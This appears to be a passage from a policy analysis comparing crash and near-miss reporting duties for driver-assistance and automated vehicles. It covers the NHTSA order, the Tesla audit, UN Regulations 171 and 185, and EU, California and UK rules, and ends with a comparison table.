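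Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to be required to identify and report crashes if they are technically able to receive data from their cars or monitor their performance. This would remove the advantage companies now gain by collecting less data. But "technically able" would need a limit, because almost any connected car could send more data than it does. NHTSA could instead require a short message whenever an airbag deploys, stating whether driver assistance had been on in the previous 30 seconds. The agency kept its definition unchanged.

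### The audit of Tesla's late reports

A company can also receive data about a crash and fail to recognise that a crash occurred. This may have happened at Tesla. NHTSA opened an audit on 19 August 2025 because Tesla had reported crashes late, filing many of the reports in a single batch and others one after another (NHTSA, *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers*, 2025). Tesla attributed the timing to a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

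NHTSA's October 2025 letter to Tesla shows where the agency suspected the losses had occurred. It asked for a chronology of interruptions in telemetry and in the software that searches Tesla's databases, and asked about communication problems in parts of the cars. Some data sources had not identified crashes as intended. Tesla had since begun to process this "older data", and NHTSA asked whether it had finished. The agency also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and that *The Independent* had covered.

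Whether Tesla broke the rules depends partly on when it had notice of each crash. If a crash record sat on a server for four months before anyone found it, the words "in any form" in the definition of notice support counting from the day the record arrived. Tesla could reply that a company does not know about a crash while faulty software hides the record. NHTSA asked for the date of first notice for every late report, so the outcome may depend on that date.

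The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. If each day of delay counted separately, 50 reports that were each 100 days late would reach the limit. Counting delays this way would give companies a strong reason to examine the data they receive.

Outsiders may not learn what went wrong, because developers can ask regulators to keep parts of their responses confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment*, dated 21 November 2025, Tesla asked NHTSA to do this for the marked parts of its initial response.

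### The 2026 renewal and the case against near-miss reports

Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information from companies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a request without a valid approval number. The budget office had approved the crash reports for three years in March 2023, and NHTSA applied to reinstate the approval in 2026. Its notice of May 2026 included an estimate of the work involved:

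| Type of submission | Expected number a year |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance, five-day reports | 3,704 |
| ADS, five-day reports | 2,810 |
| ADS, monthly reports | 2,615 |
| Updates to five-day reports | 445 |
| **Total** | **9,574** |

NHTSA assumed each report would take about two hours, half of it an engineer's time and the rest divided among two managers and a lawyer. The total came to 19,208 hours a year across about 110 companies, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. The total under the previous approval was 31,319 hours.

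Some commenters wanted companies to report near misses, or cases where an automated system successfully intervened. NHTSA declined because this would increase the burden. It had designed the order to give early warning of defects and had limited it to the types of crash that had most often helped its investigations. In the agency's experience, even minor collisions are less likely to lead to useful action.

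NHTSA's objection is strong if developers had to file the current form for every near miss. In the earlier example of a million cars, the selective trigger produced 82 reports a day, or about 30,000 a year. At two hours each, they would take 60,000 hours, three times the estimated burden of the whole programme. But most of those reports were false alarms, and a developer could summarise the rest automatically. A monthly count of confirmed steering dives for each software version, along with miles driven, would take far less work than a form for each event. NHTSA also declined to require mileage, saying the order is not meant to compare companies.

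In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey of 2,228 American adults, 89 per cent said companies should have to report collisions or "other incidents that jeopardize safety" involving their self-driving vehicles. This suggests that the public would support a wider reporting duty, though the question was about self-driving vehicles, and general support does not determine which near misses are worth reporting.

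The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry association, argued that NHTSA had already underestimated the burden, because a maker has to review every crash it hears about to decide which ones it must report. In 2018–2022 the industry sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices of injury, death or property damage a year under a different reporting programme. If each took half an hour to check, checking them would take 9,000 hours a year. Many of the vehicles involved had no driver assistance, so the figure is a rough guide, but the association is right that counting only submitted reports leaves out the time spent reviewing crashes that don't qualify.

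The association also wanted NHTSA to stop collecting reports about driver assistance. It argued that the driver must remain in control and that the agency can learn about defects from consumer complaints and other reports. NHTSA replied that the crash reports had informed many investigations. Without them, the agency would depend more on drivers to recognise that the system had contributed to a crash, which they may not be able to do after a sudden swerve.

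The association also proposed shortening the engagement window from 30 seconds to five, as in a UN regulation on driver assistance. NHTSA kept 30 seconds to allow for handovers and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. Five seconds would cover most dives that lead directly to a crash, but it could exclude crashes in which the driver overcorrects, partly recovers and then loses control. It might have excluded up to 12 of the 55 crashes in EA22-002 that followed an accidental override.

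Other comments concerned what the public can see. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the name of the system version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and all or part of the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports objected most strongly to redacting the written accounts, because they can explain how a crash happened. For a steering dive, the account might be the only public field that shows the car turned unexpectedly before the driver corrected it. NHTSA lists IIHS among the commenters who raised issues with the reporting requirements and the published data, but it made no changes to the order in response.

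NHTSA also rejected suggestions for independent verification, including cryptographic audit records similar to the hashes an independent body could store. It considered new hardware or software standards outside the scope of a crash-reporting order and argued that verification would delay the reports. A hash would not have to delay them if the car sent it automatically with the snapshot, but NHTSA would need a separate rule to require that.

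### A permanent rule and the duty to report defects

The current version of the order runs for three years from its issue on 24 April 2025, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* reports that the agency announced plans to propose one when the order was still due to expire in April 2026. In May 2026 it was still planning a proposal. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (19 November 2026) covers new proposals on tyres and vehicle lighting but none on crash reports. The article covers only selected projects, so this is weak evidence that NHTSA had not yet proposed the regulation.

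A formal rulemaking would give companies and the public another chance to argue about near misses, notice and the engagement window. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance on ADS, which may include a chapter on collecting and reporting data and could describe good practice for near misses. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a comment period that runs until 31 July 2027.

Regardless of the order, federal law already requires a maker that decides its vehicles have a safety defect to notify NHTSA within five working days of that decision. This applies even without a crash, as in Tesla's October 2021 recall.

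The duty to report safety defects is the only American federal duty that could cover a swerve the driver corrected. If engineers find that the lane detector repeatedly mistakes asphalt seams for lane lines, and the company decides that this is an unreasonable safety risk, it must report the defect. The report covers the software problem, so one filing may describe hundreds of swerves. But the deadline starts when the company makes that decision, which it can postpone by continuing to investigate. NHTSA can challenge the delay if the evidence should have led to an earlier decision, but it needs access to that evidence.

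### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

The global rules of June 2026 consist of two texts, because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is meant to work in other systems as well, including in the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. A global technical regulation becomes binding in a country only after that country puts it into its own law.

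The UN regulation is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the countries object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. It applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles with an ADS. It would cover the steering dive only if an ADS had been driving.

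Both texts require makers to monitor their vehicles in service and report certain occurrences, which include more than collisions. One reportable occurrence is an ADS's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, normally a safe stop, when it needs to. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out in April 2026 that this category omits cars that stop in an unsafe place and cars that come into conflict with other road users while coming to a stop. A car that swerves towards the verge and then drives on would not be reportable under this category either, because it never needed to stop.

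The regulation uses delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during an impact, as one criterion for whether a collision is severe enough to report. Suppose a 500 kg quadricycle travelling at 20 km/h hits a stationary 1,500 kg car and the two move on together. Their shared speed would be 5 km/h, so the quadricycle's speed would change by 15 km/h and the car's by 5 km/h. If the threshold were 8 km/h, the collision would meet the criterion for the quadricycle but not for the car. The United Kingdom has questioned how the criterion applies to these light vehicles.

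That was one of many problems on a British list for the October 2026 meeting of the group responsible for the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the definition of a critical occurrence uses logically inconsistent language. Other problems on the list are the unclear fit between the thresholds for reportable occurrences and the categories for systemic problems, and reporting templates that divide the damaged areas of a vehicle in conflicting ways. These flaws could lead two makers to classify the same scrape differently, and authorities would then be unable to add up their reports.

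On 2 October the European Commission proposed replacing vague occurrence classes with objective, measurable criteria. The proposal includes delta-V thresholds for every type of vehicle, longer reporting templates, and confidentiality rules for shared data. It would also link reports to corrective action and to a review of the vehicle's approval, so that filing reports alone would not satisfy the rules. The proposal is a candidate for the second phase of the work and has not changed the regulation.

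The Commission also wants safety performance indicators that show risk before a collision. A paper it presented that month tested several on data from SHRP2, an American study of people driving their own cars that recorded 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with 0.832. These are good results, but an authority would still need to know the false-alarm rates in a large fleet. It would also need an indicator that compares the car's path with the real lane, to detect a sudden swerve on an empty road.

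### European rules already in force

The EU requires reports on fully automated vehicles under a 2022 regulation, amended in 2026 (consolidated text dated 24 March). The European Commission distinguishes between in-service monitoring, which covers data that the manufacturer and others collect, and in-service reporting, which covers data that the manufacturer passes on to show how safely the automated driving system performs. A sudden swerve could therefore appear in the monitoring data without being reported individually.

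As first adopted, the regulation distinguished between critical and non-critical occurrences. Critical occurrences were broadly collisions with an injury, an airbag deployment or substantial damage. Non-critical ones could include an emergency manoeuvre that prevented a collision. Manufacturers had one month to report certain occurrences that they needed to remedy, and also had to report yearly. The regulation covered more types of event than the American order, which covers only events with an impact.

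These rules cover only fully automated vehicles, however, so the driver in the running example does not fit them. Under the 2022 text, a vehicle that also had a manual mode could switch modes only at a standstill, so nobody could have taken over the steering during a dive, and the ADS would have had to correct itself.

For driver assistance, UN Regulation No. 171, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, requires makers to notify the approval authority "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence they become aware of, if the system was on or had been on within the previous five seconds. As in the United States, makers don't have to report events they never hear about. A corrected dive without an impact would probably not qualify as safety-critical, although the maker may learn a great deal from it.

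### California's disengagement reports

California's DMV regulates ADS vehicles on the state's roads, but these rules don't cover driver assistance. Under its long-standing testing rules, companies must report disengagements each year, including those where the technology failed or the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. If a car veered suddenly and the test driver corrected it, the company would therefore have to report the event even without a collision. Collisions that cause damage, injury or death require a separate report within ten days.

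The public has often treated miles between disengagements as a measure of quality. *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (Templeton, 2019) argued that the state should measure how safely companies test, and that the existing measure could push them to behave unsafely. Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles with identical software. One tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and they do so 20 times. The other tells them to wait, and they take over five times. The second company appears four times as good, although its testing is more dangerous.

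His criticism applies to using disengagements as a score. A description of each dive would still help the DMV recognise a repeated error, especially if the company also explained what the software had planned and what the driver had seen. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with narrower reports on system failures and data on events such as hard braking. Depending on how the DMV defines a failure, the proposed rules could exclude a dive in which every component worked but the software misread the road.

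A state law that took effect in July 2026 also lets police officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when an ADS vehicle breaks a traffic rule. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV. Such a notice could document a robotaxi crossing a solid line during a dive, if an officer sees it.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out a framework for Great Britain but leaves most reporting details to later regulations. It does not list reportable events or set a deadline for each type of report. Under the Act, the government will authorise self-driving vehicles and hold a company responsible for how each one drives. The government can require that company to collect and share safety information, and the government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general.

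Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence for the responsible company to give false safety information or withhold required information. An omission like Cruise's could therefore have criminal consequences in Britain. The government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027. Until the regulations are final, a developer cannot know whether it will have to report a steering dive that causes no damage. The authorisation system does not cover driver assistance, because a human driver remains responsible.

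### Four outcomes of the steering dive

In every case in the table, the system was on when the dive began and any collision followed within five seconds. In the kerb case, the car scuffs a wheel and nobody is hurt. In the last case, the diving car touches nothing, but somebody alleges that it caused the other crash. The entries for UN Regulations 171 and 185 are tentative because the outcome depends on how authorities interpret the regulations' definitions. The EU entries follow the 2022 categories.

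| Regime | Corrected by the driver | Minor kerb damage | Airbag deployment | Another car crashes while avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, driver assistance | No | No | Yes, within five days of notice | Only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vulnerable road user is struck |
| US order, ADS | No | Yes, in a monthly report | Yes, within five days of notice | Within five days if serious or a vehicle needs towing; monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000 |
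| US defect duty | If the maker decides there is a safety defect | Same | Same | Same |
| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | Probably not | Probably not | Very likely, as soon as practical | Possibly, if the maker learns of it |
| UN Regulation 185, ADS, not yet in force | Probably not | Depends on the impact and damage | Very likely | Uncertain |
| EU regulation, fully automated vehicles | No driver can correct it; the vehicle's own correction may be a non-critical occurrence | Probably a non-critical occurrence | Critical occurrence | Depends on the harm and the vehicle's part in the crash |
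| California, ADS testing under the long-standing rules | Yes, in the yearly disengagement report | Yes, within ten days | Yes, within ten days | Probably, if the test vehicle's driving led to the crash |
| Great Britain, authorised ADS | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
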